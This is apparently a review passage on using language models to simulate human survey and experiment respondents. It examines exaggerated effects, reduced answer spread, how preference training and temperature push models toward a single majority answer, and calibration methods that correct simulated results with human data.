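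A reader needs the average and the standard deviation in each condition, for both people and model, to separate the two errors. Few of these studies report these prominently. Park and colleagues publish the share of runs that gave each answer to the nine uniform questions, so readers can calculate the differences in percentage points. For the scarf and the coat, their main results give only *d*. *Can AI replace human subjects?* combines experiments with many different scales, which requires standardised effects, so its headline figures mix the two errors. A count of significant results, as in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, also mixes them, and it depends on the number of runs.

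Ashokkumar and colleagues compared simulated answers between conditions. If their factor of two refers to differences in averages, a narrow spread of answers can't explain it. GPT-4 might have reacted too strongly to the messages, or it might have given the most common answer in each condition, which exaggerates the difference whenever a message changes which answer has a narrow majority. The share of simulated respondents giving each answer would help to show which explanation is right.

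### Adding noise to predictions

A model that left out people's mistakes would give answers with too little spread, without expressing stronger opinions. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on correlations between questionnaires. It used data from 816 people in China who had answered 20 questions about their personality and nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. The researchers gave each model one person's personality answers and had it predict that person's answers to the other questionnaires.

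The models reproduced which traits go together but exaggerated how strongly. Liu and colleagues measured the exaggeration with an amplification factor, *k*, the slope of a line relating the models' correlations to the human ones. A *k* of 1 means no overall exaggeration. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a *k* of 1.42, and every model tested was above 1.

Random error weakens correlations. Suppose the true correlation between stress and anxiety is 0.60, but a quarter of the variation in each questionnaire's scores is random error. The observed correlation is then 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. A model that reproduced the true relationship without error would show a correlation of 0.60 and have a *k* of 1.33, even though it did not exaggerate the relationship.

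Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that this is what happens:

- When they corrected the human correlations for error, the models' *k* fell to about 1.0.
- When they kept only the 309 people who had not rushed through the questionnaires, the human correlations grew slightly stronger, with a *k* of 1.08 relative to the full sample.
- When they added increasing random noise to a set of predictions, *k* fell from 1.55 to 1.12.

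The noise experiment supports the consistency account because it kept the method of prediction the same and changed only the reliability of the answers, and most of the apparent exaggeration disappeared.

However, a linear regression made the predictions, not a language model. Independent noise always weakens correlations on average, so the experiment could hardly have turned out differently. It shows that noiseless answers can produce this much amplification, but not that they caused it in the language models.

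Besides mistakes, a regression leaves out real differences between people. It gives the same prediction to everyone with the same personality answers, even if one of them has just lost a job and is under far more stress. Leaving out these differences also strengthens the correlations. Language models that saw only the 20 answers had the same limitation. This may be why the models with the highest *k* also predicted individuals best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a *k* of 1.62, and its predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.44 on average. For Gemini, the figures were 1.41 and 0.37. Leaving out what can't be predicted makes guesses about individuals more accurate, but it also makes the predictions vary too little overall, much like those of the agent that guesses the majority's answer every time.

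The correction for error also has a weakness, because Liu and colleagues applied it only to the human data, though the models' answers were not perfectly consistent either. On a standard measure of how well a questionnaire's questions agree with each other, the models averaged 0.87 and people 0.75. That gap would produce a *k* of roughly 0.87 ÷ 0.75 = 1.16. Gemini's *k* was 1.41 on the nine predicted questionnaires alone, so by this rough calculation from averages, greater consistency would explain less than half of the excess over 1.

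The result also doesn't carry over directly to treatment effects. Adding noise to ratings increases their spread without changing the difference in averages, as long as the ratings don't hit the ends of the scale. For the model in the policy example that varies too little, noise with a standard deviation of 17.3 would raise the total standard deviation to 20 and lower *d* to the human value of 0.25. Enough noise would also lower *d* to 0.25 for the model that reacts too strongly, but that model would still predict a gain of 10 points instead of 5. In choices between two options, however, random mistakes shrink the effect itself.

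### Correcting simulated effects with human data

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of justifying a simulated result. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matched people in earlier studies and assume that it will again. In statistical calibration, they collect some human data in the new study and use it to correct the model. Halving GPT-4's predictions because they were twice as large as they should have been in 70 earlier experiments would be heuristic validation, since it relies on the next experiment resembling those 70.

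For an example of calibration, suppose a researcher randomly selects 400 people from a list of 10,000 and runs an experiment on them. A message raises their support for a policy by 4 points. The researcher also has a model predict the answers of everyone on the list, and the predicted effect is 9 points for the 400 and 10 points for the whole list. The corrected estimate is

human effect + *w* × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect for the human sample).

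With the weight *w* set to 1, this gives 4 + (10 − 9) = 5 points. The model exaggerates both the 10 and the 9, so most of the exaggeration cancels. The remaining point suggests that the message works slightly less well on the 400 than on the rest of the list. A model that doubles every effect would double this gap too, so a weight of about one half, which gives 4.5, would be better. Any weight chosen in advance gives the right answer on average, however bad the predictions are, because the 400 are a random sample of the list. A poor weight only makes the estimate less precise.

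If the model is deterministic and ignores who is answering, it might give 60 to everyone who hasn't seen the message and 70 to everyone who has. The predicted effect is then 10 points for both the 400 and the whole list, so the term in brackets is zero and the estimate is always the 4 points measured in humans. Uniform predictions are therefore useless for this purpose, while exaggeration is a minor fault because the weight can adjust for it.

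Several estimators take this approach, including some that tune the correction separately for the treatment and control groups. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) establish when each one improves precision. Their software helps researchers choose an estimator and divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

Predictions can also help when every participant is human. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, study this use. If a model can predict from someone's background that they will give a high rating whichever message they see, the researcher can subtract that expectation and get a clearer view of the message's effect, much as researchers already adjust for age or education. If the predictions correlate with the outcomes at *r*, the adjustment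 is worth as much as multiplying the number of participants by about

1 / (1 − *r*²).

That would mean 16–24% more participants at the correlations of 0.37 to 0.44 that Gemini and Claude achieved on the personality questionnaires. Correlation ignores scale, so a model whose predictions are all twice as far from the average as they should be is just as useful here as a correctly scaled one.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) tests such adjustments in three case studies. The predictions added little precision in two of them. In the third, they improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by up to nearly 60% would, which by this formula would require a correlation of about 0.6.

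## Repeated answers from one model compared with human disagreement

Simulated experiments compare answers across conditions, but a simpler kind of study asks a model the same question many times and compares the spread of its answers with the spread among people. Taubenfeld and colleagues did this with 2,262 dilemmas that someone might bring to a chatbot, such as whether to confront a coworker who is spreading lies about them.

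### Advice on everyday dilemmas

The researchers based the dilemmas on 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote the statements as general advice, such as trying to see someone's side when you are upset with them. A language model then wrote 16 short requests for help based on each piece of advice. Each request offers two actions, one that follows the advice and one that goes against it. Three people checked each request, and the researchers kept only those that all three approved.

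For each dilemma, ten raters from a pool of 550, who lived mostly in the US and UK, chose the preferable action. In 7% of cases they said the two actions were about equally good, which the researchers counted as half a vote for each. The 25 models had to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because without this rule most of them often said that both options were possible. The rule makes each reply more decisive than a chatbot's usual advice, but it doesn't require a model to choose the same action 20 times.

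For each dilemma, the researchers calculated the share of raters who preferred the action that showed the trait, such as the more empathetic one, and the share of a model's 20 answers that recommended it. The distributional gap is the absolute difference:

|human share − model share|.

With two options, this equals the total variation distance. Directional alignment requires only that both shares fall on the same side of one half, so in this case it is the same as modal alignment.

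### Where the raters disagreed

When raters split about evenly, many models had a gap close to 0.50, the largest possible for an even split. On average, a model still gave the same recommendation in over 91% of its answers. That consistency probably comes largely from post-training, and it doesn't show which side the models took. An agent that always sided with a 55% majority would be just as consistent as one that always sided with the other 45%. The result is therefore equally compatible with majority-following and any other firm rule.

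Ten raters are too few to tell an even split from a moderate majority. The table shows what happens when ten raters come from populations with different true splits.

| True split | Chance that ten raters split 5–5 | Average share on the larger side |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 62% |
| 65/35 | 15% | 68% |
| 80/20 | 3% | 80% |

Some dilemmas that divided the ten raters evenly must have a real majority in the population, which a model could be following. In other dilemmas, the raters will have shown a majority where the population has none. Chance also inflates the distributional gap. If people were split 50/50 and a model answered with exactly those odds, the gap would still average about 0.15. That is far below 0.50, so the small samples can't explain the models' consistency.

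Taubenfeld and colleagues compared different models by taking one answer from each of ten. On average, at least 83% of these answers were on the same side, even where raters were divided. The result was similar when the researchers allowed only one model per developer. For comparison, ten other raters would average 62% agreement if the population were evenly split and 68% if it were split 65/35. Ten models that each picked a side at random and then kept to it would also average 62%, so the models' leanings are related. The models might all tend towards the side they estimate a narrow majority prefers, sometimes incorrectly, or they might share leanings that have little to do with what people prefer.

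### One person asked many times

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation between one model's runs as "noise around a single fixed judgment". The closest human counterpart is therefore the variation in one person's repeated answers to the same question.

On the pair that split respondents 63/37 in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, the average person gave their own more frequent answer 85.8% of the time. The models' 91% is only about five percentage points higher. The size of this difference is uncertain because the two studies used different dilemmas, but it is much smaller than the gap between 91% and the 50% of an evenly divided population.

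*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on personality questions that appeared twice in the same questionnaire. People repeated their answer about 73% of the time. The nine models ranged from 54% for a Qwen model to 99% for Gemma 4, and seven of them were more consistent than people. The gap was similar for another set of questions that were reworded without changing their meaning. People gave the same answer about 85% of the time, and eight of the models always did.

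A model can repeat its answers without having a coherent view. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but in about 21% of cases it answered opposite statements as if both were true or both were false. People did this in about 8% of cases.

Models also differ in how much their repeated answers vary. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated answers at a temperature of 1.0 reproduced 72% of the variability among people for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. A deterministic agent therefore approximates Claude Opus well on these tasks, but it approximates GPT-5.2 poorly.

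### Where the raters agreed

Taubenfeld and colleagues also looked at dilemmas on which at least eight of the ten raters agreed. When agreement was between 80% and 90%, the larger models, including some frontier models, usually recommended the majority's action in 80–85% of dilemmas. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance.

Majority-following can't explain most of the 15–20%. An agent that always followed the population's majority would appear wrong only when most of the ten raters chose the action that is less popular in the population. If every true split were equally common, an action with eight votes out of ten would be the less popular one in the population about 3% of the time.

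When eight of ten raters agree, two disagree, so the average rater goes against the majority 20% of the time. A frontier model that goes against the majority in 15–20% of these dilemmas does so about as often as an ordinary person, so the result isn't evidence of extreme preferences either. The model would still be a poor source of consensus advice.

A model might still stand out on particular dilemmas. Several models recommended expressing emotions where raters preferred composure. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Nine-tenths of the raters' votes were for hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. In another, someone has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters would have waited, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Grok 4 may recommend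 taking more financial risk than people would, or its answer may have relied on the user being able to cancel. A researcher could test these explanations by raising the trip's price until the recommendation changed, or by ruling out a refund.

Models were more reliable in the clearest kidney choices. Dickerson and colleagues included pairs in which one patient was better on every attribute. More than 90% of people usually chose that patient, and the models reliably did too. These choices require no trade-off, unlike the advice dilemmas, which always set one consideration against another.

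### Verdicts on real disputes

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 1,618 personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" They rewrote the posts and removed any that a model still recognised as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they then asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as people had given, 32 on average. The gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts was small when nearly all the people agreed. In the dilemmas that divided people most, it rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often settled on "acceptable".

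Across all dilemmas, the average gap for OpenAI's best models was 0.25, roughly what a model that always gave the majority's answer would score. Such a model's gap on each dilemma equals the minority's share, which averages about 25% because the dilemmas were spread almost evenly between 50% and 100% agreement.

Although the averages match, these models did not behave like a majority-follower. In the most divided dilemmas, a majority-follower's gap would be between 0.40 and 0.50, so these models were less firm than a majority-follower there. To reach the same average, they must have had larger gaps than a majority-follower on some of the clearer dilemmas, either by wavering or by taking the unpopular side.

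The models' reasons were concentrated too. Their ten most common moral values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

### Answers on a scale

A model that settles on one answer always ends up at 0% or 100% when there are only two options, but on a scale it can settle in the middle. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, described 42 property disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 models or versions of models. Each person divided 100 points of ownership between the claimants, and each model did so five times.

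People shared a single view in 18 disputes and formed opposing camps in 14, while the models shared a single view in 28 and formed opposing camps in 5. The models agreed with each other more than people did, but their individual judgments were milder because they divided ownership more evenly.

| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person forges a sword from another's iron | The maker | Two camps, around 14 and 70 | One view, around 70 |
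| Two people share a tent that one of them bought | The buyer | Two camps, around 51 and 100 | One view, around 70 |
| One person uncovers a piece of amber, a wave takes it, and another picks it up | The later finder | One view, around 100 | Two camps, around 40 and 70 |

In the sword dispute, the models sided with the larger group of people, as an agent that always followed the majority would. In the tent dispute, they chose a division between those the two groups favoured. An agent that always gave the average human answer would do something similar, and it would look moderate even if it never varied. The amber dispute fits neither pattern, because the models disagreed with each other where people agreed.

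### Scores that compare distributions

A model can give the most popular answer every time and still match the human distribution poorly. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose between three brands of instant noodles under 12 different promotions. The paper compares predicted and actual shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Always predicting the most popular brand for each promotion gave a divergence of 0.216, compared with 0.074 for ignoring the promotions and predicting the overall shares every time.

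A model that always follows the majority makes only a small error when most people agree. In the same experiment, about 95% of people bought at least one packet of noodles. Four models bought noodles under every promotion, which matched the majority choice, so their purchase rate was only about five percentage points too high.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early score of this kind, based on opinion polls. It tested nine models, now long out of date, on OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 Pew Research questions. Instead of sampling answers, it used the probability that a model gave to each option. It measured how far these probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the human shares, divided this by the greatest possible distance, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if everyone polled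 gives the first answer on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", a model that always gives the second answer scores 0.67, and one that always gives the last scores 0.

By this measure, each of 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public than any model was. When compared with political moderates, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human preferences, scored 0.705, while the base model davinci scored 0.792. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99.

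Santurkar and colleagues then sharpened each political group's answers towards its most common one. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. At least part of its low score therefore comes from leaving out minority views within each group, so the score doesn't show that its opinions were unusual.

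The table shows what two simple agents would score on a question with two options. One always gives the group's majority answer, and the other tosses a coin.

| Split within the group | Majority-follower's score | Coin-tosser's score |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 75/25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

When the majority is smaller than 75%, the agent with no information about the group scores higher. Its score depends entirely on how divided the group is.

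Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this explains many published results. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that labelling an option "A" biased every model's answers, with small models especially likely to pick that option. After averaging over different orders of the options, they found that base models gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more, but were still closer to an even split across the options than to people's answers in the survey. Even GPT-4, the model closest to people, was nearer to their answers than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

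A model like this resembles the coin-tosser, so it appears to agree best with the groups that are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA's polls. Base models had seemed to represent people with low incomes and political moderates best, and these groups' answers were closest to an even split across the options. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models had seemed to represent poorly, were among the furthest from an even split.

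The objection is weaker for some later models. Three large chat models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, didn't fit the pattern before the adjustment for option order. The objection also doesn't refute the finding that text-davinci-003 concentrated its answers, since Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. But a concentrated model has the opposite problem, because if it follows every group's majority, it scores best against groups that are nearly unanimous. A researcher who wants to rank groups by this score should first calculate what two simple models would score on the same questions, one that always gives the majority answer and one that answers at random. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided the bias towards particular option letters by letting models reply in their own words.

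### Shared answers and common words

The models may agree because they all pick whatever is most common in human writing. *The One-Word Census* tests this with 96 requests such as "Name a tree." The October 2026 version put each request to 105 models, usually eight times per model. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and carrot made up 92% for vegetables.

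Yet the models' favourite was the answer most common in ordinary text, of all those they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but it received only 4 of 828 answers. Asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, though it ranks 113th in text frequency among the 122 words they gave. More common words tended to receive more answers, but the link was weak. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to text frequency, the favourite would have received 12% of the answers on average, rather than the 63% it did receive.

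How often people write a word is different from how often they would give it as an answer, because people write "potato" for many reasons besides naming a vegetable. The census's comparison with American students is a better test. When each model's most frequent answer counted as one vote, the models and the students had the same most popular answer in only 5 of 14 categories. An agent that gave the students' most common answer would have differed from the models' favourite in the other nine. Some differences depend on who the respondents were. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

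In word association, the answers that models repeat look more human-like. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), people gave an average of 38.4 different first responses to each cue word. Three models, answering 100 times at a temperature of 1, averaged 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4. But the responses that the models repeated most often tended to be more typical of people's. A typical response isn't necessarily the most common one, so a model that repeats it may not be following the majority.

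## Why trained models settle on one answer and what temperature can change

Post-training and a low sampling temperature can each make a model repeat one answer, and the formulas behind the two effects are nearly the same.

### How preference training sharpens a majority

Many assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two replies, and a separate reward model learns to score replies in a way that predicts their picks. The assistant then learns to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as (the reference model). A number β sets the size of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that this procedure can turn a preference held by a modest majority of raters into one the assistant expresses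 almost every time.

Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers reply A to reply B. The reward model uses the logit rule from the flat example, so it predicts the raters' picks correctly when A's score leads B's by

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

For an 80/20 split, the lead is ln 4, or about 1.39. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With this penalty, the best possible trained model takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by *e*<sup>score/β</sup>, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In terms of *p*, this means

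π(A) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(A) × *p*<sup>1/β</sup>,

where π is the trained model's probability and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model's. The same formula gives B's probability, with 1 − *p* in place of *p*.

If the reference model gives both replies the same probability, the odds of A over B become (*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>1/β</sup>. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 among raters become 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million to one, and the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

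| Raters who prefer A | Model at β = 1 | Model at β = 0.1 | Model at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 65% | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Here 1/β corresponds to λ, the choice consistency in the logit rule. At β = 0.1, the trained model ranks the replies by the same scores as the raters but chooses ten times as consistently as they do as a group. It can therefore give the same answer almost every time without having a stronger preference than theirs. However, it follows what most raters pick, which may differ from the answers they would give themselves.

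The formula also ignores why raters disagree. An 80/20 split could come from raters who want different things or from raters who are each inconsistent, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that pairwise comparisons can't show whether there are different types of rater. If the disagreement is mostly error, sharpening is useful because it works like a majority vote, but if the raters actually want different things, it removes the minority's view. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate for one of their datasets and think much of it is noise.

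### What the derivation assumes

The 99.9999% is a theoretical limit that nobody has measured in a real assistant. It requires a reward model that reproduces *p* exactly, an assistant flexible enough to represent any distribution over replies, and training that finds the best solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats this solution as an idealisation, which real training approximates only when it runs close to convergence. A developer who stops training earlier gets a model between the reference model and the sharpened one.

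The reward model's assumptions can fail too. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has the same ideal solution as training with a reward model, but Raheja and Pochhi note that it enforces the penalty only at that solution, not during training, so it overfits more easily.

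Sharpening can also happen without further training. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model drafts several replies and the software returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model drafts A half the time and the reward model scores every A slightly above every B. With four drafts, the user sees B only if all four are B, so A appears 94% of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for this method that holds whether or not training has converged.

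### Preference collapse

In the examples so far, the reference model favoured neither answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when it does favour one. The paper concentrates on β = 1, where a reference model that favoured neither answer would produce a trained model that matches the raters' shares exactly. Suppose 65% of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives A a probability of 1% and B 99%. After training, the model still gives A less than 2% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the reference model never gives a reply, and training can't make the model give it, however many raters like it.

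The trained model is nearly deterministic, but it doesn't necessarily follow the majority of raters. In this example, it almost always gives the answer that 35% of them prefer. Training from the same reference model with β = 0.1 would produce a model that answers A 83% of the time, because the weaker penalty lets the raters' preference outweigh the reference model's and exaggerates their majority. With no penalty, the reference model has no influence, and a 51/49 split among raters becomes 100/0.

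Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies to the same prompt with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token has a probability of one half, a reply of 20 tokens is about a million times as likely as one of 40. This explanation applies to whole paragraphs, but hardly to surveys in which the model answers with a single letter.

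### Two remedies and their costs

The KL penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model close to the reference model, and it rewards the model for spreading its probability over many replies. Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives these jobs separate weights, β for closeness and α for spread. The ideal solution becomes

π(A) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(A)<sup>β/α</sup> × *p*<sup>1/α</sup>.

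When α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. When α is 1, the model reproduces the raters' shares, apart from any remaining influence of the reference model. That influence is small at β = 0.1. Even the reference model that gave A only 1% would shift a 65/35 split only to 54/46.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B. Replies became more varied as α rose, but their quality eventually fell, and the best results came from values between ordinary training and α = 1. On easy and medium maths problems, ordinary training did best. On the hardest school-level problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10%, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The main experiments covered variety, maths and confidence on factual questions, so they don't show whether the method would reproduce a population's split on a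 matter of opinion.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to drop the closeness term and keep the reward for spread, which means setting α = 1 and β = 0 in the formula above. They prove that, under their assumptions, this is essentially the only penalty that makes the model match the reward model's preferences exactly. But without the reference model, little keeps the text readable. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, rose from about 7 to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B.

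They therefore applied the new term only to replies that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. The table shows one setting of this version on Llama-2-7B, with β = 1.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
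| Entropy (variety of replies) | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The match improved by about 30%, but replies became more than twice as long and slightly less natural. They were also less varied overall, even though the remedy was meant to protect minority preferences. Because the target was the reward model's preferences, any bias in the reward model would carry over to the model trained on it.

### What temperature does to a choice between two answers

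For each possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit. If A's logit exceeds B's by a gap *g*, the log-odds of A over B at temperature *T* are *g*/*T*, so the probability of A is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>).

Sampling at temperature *T* follows the same logit rule, with 1/*T* as the consistency. A temperature of 0.1 raises the model's odds to the tenth power, just as training at β = 0.1 does to the raters' odds. The two exponents multiply. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, training at β = 0.1 turns a 51% majority of raters into a 60% probability, and sampling at a temperature of 0.1 raises that to 98%.

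For a model to choose A 70% of the time, *g*/*T* has to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the gap is 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), *T* has to be 14/0.85, or about 16.5. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of this size in GPT-4o. Its interface allows temperatures up to 2, at which a model with a 14-nat gap still chooses A 99.9% of the time.

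Even with no upper limit on temperature, a single setting generally can't match people's answers on several questions at once. In this example, the model has a different gap on each of three questions, and its usual answer to each is the one most people give.

| People | Model's gap | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 | 98.8% | **90.0%** | 70.7% | 60.8% |
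| 65% | 6.2 | 99.8% | 95.7% | 77.6% | **65.0%** |
| 55% | 1.0 | 73.1% | 62.2% | **55.0%** | 52.5% |

Each question needs its own temperature. At a temperature of 10, the model matches people on the question that splits them 65/35 but produces only a mild majority where 90% of people agree. Temperature never changes which answer is more likely. If the model is more likely to answer B where most people answer A, raising the temperature can move it towards an even split but not past it.

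A single temperature would work if the model's gaps were proportional to the human log-odds. Ideal preference training from an even-handed reference model would produce such gaps, and a temperature of 1/β would recover the raters' shares. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer with stated probabilities, its gaps were not proportional in this way. By the formula, a 70/30 request needed a temperature of about 17. The top two answers needed about 7 in a 50/30/20 request and at least 56 in a five-way request that began 40/30. When the request was to split evenly between two answers, the gap was 9.2, which no finite temperature could close completely.

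### Why high temperatures damage longer text

In a multiple-choice survey, a researcher can discard any reply that isn't one of the options. Longer text has no such safeguard, because the temperature applies to every token and each token influences those that follow.

Suppose that at each step one token makes sense and 50,000 others, roughly the vocabulary size of OPT-1.3B, would turn the text into nonsense. Suppose also that each nonsensical token is 20 nats below the sensible one. At a temperature of 1, the nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of about 0.01%, and a text of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing none of them. At 1.5, their combined probability is 7.5%, and the chance that the text contains none falls to about 1 in 2,400. Real text usually allows several sensible continuations, but a higher temperature still makes a huge number of very unlikely tokens likely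 in total.

Slocum and colleagues saw this in practice. At a temperature of 1.4, one of their models began a two-sentence story about a doctor normally and ended in fragments of code and non-words. Above 1.5, nearly all replies were incoherent. Filters that remove the least likely tokens before each draw allowed higher temperatures, in one case up to 4. But these filters don't help recover a minority view that is 14 nats behind, because they would remove it along with the nonsense.

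Soft Preference Learning avoids part of the problem by acting on whole replies. Its ratio α/β works like a temperature that flattens the probabilities of those replies without changing their order. Slocum and colleagues raised the ratio to 11, and the output did not become mostly nonsense, though its quality fell.

### Studies at temperature zero

A temperature of zero makes any model deterministic by construction. Consider a model that gives "balcony" a probability of 60%.

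| Temperature | Chooses the balcony | Effect, 2*p* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row. A study at temperature zero would report the largest possible effect even if the model gave its preferred answer a probability of only 51%. Vida and colleagues used this setting for their self-driving car dilemmas, and Cherep and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their shopping agents. The consistency of the answers in such studies doesn't show how confident the model was. The usual answer and the point at which it switches are still informative.

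Temperature zero can be a sensible setting for studying deployed software that runs at zero. To compare a model with the spread of human answers, a researcher should sample at temperature 1 or record the model's probabilities directly, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Recording them is harder when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning. Temperature zero doesn't solve this problem, because choosing the most probable token at each step may not lead to the most probable conclusion.

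### A model that describes 70/30 and draws 100/0

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o's output distribution directly, at a temperature of 1. In each of 200 separate calls, they told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time, but it did the same without any instruction, so the result could have reflected a default preference for A. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The instruction therefore affected which answer GPT-4o gave, but the model always gave the more likely answer instead of matching the percentages.

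This is an unusually clear case of majority-following, because the prompt states the population's shares and leaves no doubt about which answer is most common. The model likewise gave one answer 98% of the time when asked for a 50/30/20 split. When told to choose 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1. On the 70/30 task, telling the model to vary its answers made the problem worse, widening the gap between A and B from 6.5 to 14.75 nats.

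To pass this test, a model only has to give A a probability of 70%, because the software does the random drawing. Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o draw its own random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.70. The numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

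The same model could describe the distributions accurately. When it was asked to state the probabilities or list 20 answers in one reply, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03. When it was asked for one answer at a time, the distance was never below 0.43 across eight ways of asking, including warnings about this failure. The lists of 20 weren't independent draws, since the model wrote nearly the same sequence each time, and the failure returned when the list had only one answer.

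Describing the distribution is easier here because the prompt contains the answer, but descriptions also matched the human shares better than individual answers did in a survey experiment where the prompt didn't give those shares. A model can produce a 100/0 result even when it can accurately describe the split as 70/30, so the result doesn't show that it mistakes a majority for a consensus.

Newer models vary more than GPT-4o on some requests:

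| Model | Most frequent answer to the 70/30 request | Favourite number from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 42 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 73 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 47 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 53 (89%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 42 (91%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 1 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 came fairly close to 70/30, but on the 50/30/20 request it gave one answer 94.5% of the time. All five newer models described the targets almost perfectly in their lists. Whether a model behaves as a deterministic agent depends on the model and the question, so researchers need to measure it each time.

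### The rise in error at each training stage

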